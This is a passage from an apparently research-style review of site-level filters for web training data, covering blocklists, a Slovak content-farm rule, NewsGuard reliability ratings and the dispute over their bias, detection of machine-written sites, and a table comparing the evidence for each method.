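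Many general-purpose blocklists target cruder material than content farms. *Olmo 3* reports removing pages whose addresses contained words banned in FineWeb or RefinedWeb, which eliminated roughly 1% of the original pool, compared with about 5% for CuraWeb's blocklist. A list of banned words would miss a how-to farm with a respectable name, and a list of known bad sites would miss a newly registered domain.

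Entries can also go out of date. The Slovak farm was almost absent before 2022, made up 38.7% of the documents from a crawl in early 2023, and had fallen to 0.39% by the last crawl in the collection. A rule written for the 2023 crawl could remove mostly legitimate pages a few years later. Builders could reduce this risk by recording which crawl dates each entry applies to.

### Reliability ratings

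Rating companies judge sites in more detail, but they cover very few. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the largest sets of expert ratings, which covers 11,520 domains. Its monthly maps of Common Crawl contain 45 to 51 million domains, so the experts have rated about one in 4,000.

Coverage is much better for news. NewsGuard, the best-known rating company, reports covering more than 35,000 sources across websites, social media and other platforms (*News Reliability Ratings*). Lühring, Metzler and colleagues found in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* that its coverage seems complete for the United States and Germany. But when *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) matched NewsGuard's ratings to Bluesky posts, only 16% of the posts with links had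 a rated source. Many of the other links presumably led to sites that aren't news, a category that includes content farms on topics like candle wax.

NewsGuard's journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), a site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering information responsibly and 7.5 for disclosing who owns and finances it. A site that repeatedly published falsehoods but met every other criterion would score 78, well above the 60 that researchers often use as the threshold for mainstream or trustworthy sites. The rating therefore measures publishing practices more than the accuracy of any page.

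Scores also depend on regular updates. Lühring and colleagues found the scores stable over time, but warn that results can shift as the database changes if sites are simply divided into trustworthy and untrustworthy. One likely reason is that a change of a few points can move a site across the cutoff. They recommend using the full score, which a dataset builder could do by repeating text from higher-scoring sites more often.

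Kondrup and colleagues tried to predict ratings for unrated sites from links, page text and changes over time. On a scale from 0 to 1, their model's predictions differed from expert scores by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.162 for the alternatives. They also report that accuracy in separating credible from unreliable sites rose from 56% to 85%. However, about 98% of the sites in that test came from collections made for detecting phishing pages, which imitate banks and other services to steal passwords. The 85% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would recognize a content farm.

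### Disputes over bias

NewsGuard has licensed its ratings to AI companies since 2023, and its critics regard the ratings as politically biased. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, published by the conservative news site Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) objected that NewsGuard rated China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as the American broadcaster Newsmax.

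According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" in 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused it of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records. The agency also approved a merger of two advertising groups on a condition that in effect barred the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings.

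NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores. In February 2026 it sued the FTC, accusing the agency of retaliating against journalism. The FTC dropped its demand in April, after three other advertising companies agreed to similar conditions in a settlement. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that a judge refused to suspend the merger condition and that NewsGuard argued its appeal in October.

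Research by Lühring and colleagues gives NewsGuard some support. Their institute, the Complexity Science Hub, announced it under the title *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. Even if the ratings have no overall bias, that doesn't prove every score is fair, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a state newspaper with orderly corrections deserves more points than a partisan broadcaster. Deleting sites based on the ratings would build those judgments into the model. Using the ratings only to detect invented publishers and repeated fabrication would raise fewer political objections but would also catch less.

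### When good and bad pages share a site

A site filter works badly when many publishers share one domain. The native speaker found nothing wrong with 5 of the 19 pages from the Slovak farm's hosting service. If that rate held for all 1.4 million pages, the rule would delete, very roughly, 370,000 acceptable ones. Some could belong to honest owners who wanted free hosting, and others could be farm pages whose stolen fragments happened to read well. The researchers didn't distinguish between the two.

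Judging each subdomain separately would be a sensible compromise, because a legitimate site could stay even if other subdomains of the same domain were spam. Sampling 15 pages from each of the 2,851 subdomains would mean checking about 43,000 pages, or 3% of the total. This wouldn't help with platforms like Facebook that put all their users on the same host, where only a page filter can separate them.

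Sites also change over time. *DeGenTWeb* compared pages dated before and after ChatGPT's release on 34,172 sites. On 14.0% of them, the newer pages scored as clearly more machine-like, far more than the 1% or so expected by chance. One site kept the same author's name throughout while its posts became shorter and more formulaic. Other domains changed purpose entirely. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later published generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. As with Space Daily, splitting such sites by crawl date would usually be better than classifying each one as a whole.

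### Which methods have the strongest evidence

The best evidence that a filter helps comes from comparing models trained with and without it. The next best is measurements on a full collection, which show how much text the filter removes and, if people check a sample, how often it is right. Simulations are weaker evidence because a live crawl or a trained model could give different results. The table lists the main methods roughly from strongest to weakest evidence and includes page filters for comparison.

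| Method | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier for page text | Trained models | Raised average scores by about 3 to 5 points over random choice |
| Removing near-copies within each crawl | Trained models | Improved scores, while removing them across all crawls hardly helped |
| Quality classifier plus a mix of central and obscure hosts | Trained models | Added 0.5 to 1.5 points to the classifier's score, but the cause is unclear |
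| Choosing well-linked hosts | Trained models | No improvement over random choice |
| Rule for the Slovak farm | Full collection, with 19 pages checked by hand | Matched 5.32% of documents, and 14 of the 19 were defective |
| General blocklists | Full collections | Removed about 1% to 5% of documents |
| *DeGenTWeb* | Test sites and a sample of Common Crawl | Very few false alarms, but missed every test site from several new models |
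| Sampling three pages per host | Simulated crawl | Up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch |
| Reliability ratings | Comparison with lists of domains and links | Covered major news sites well and the rest of the web hardly at all |

Researchers have trained models to test link scores and text classifiers, but the studies of the Slovak rule, *DeGenTWeb* and three-page sampling did not, so the site methods near the bottom aren't necessarily worse than the page filters at the top. The Slovak rule would be the easiest of the three to test. A researcher could train one model on the full collection and another without the 1.4 million documents, using the same number of tokens for both. The comparison should also include questions about the subjects the farm covers, such as loans and investments, because general benchmarks could easily miss false claims about them.
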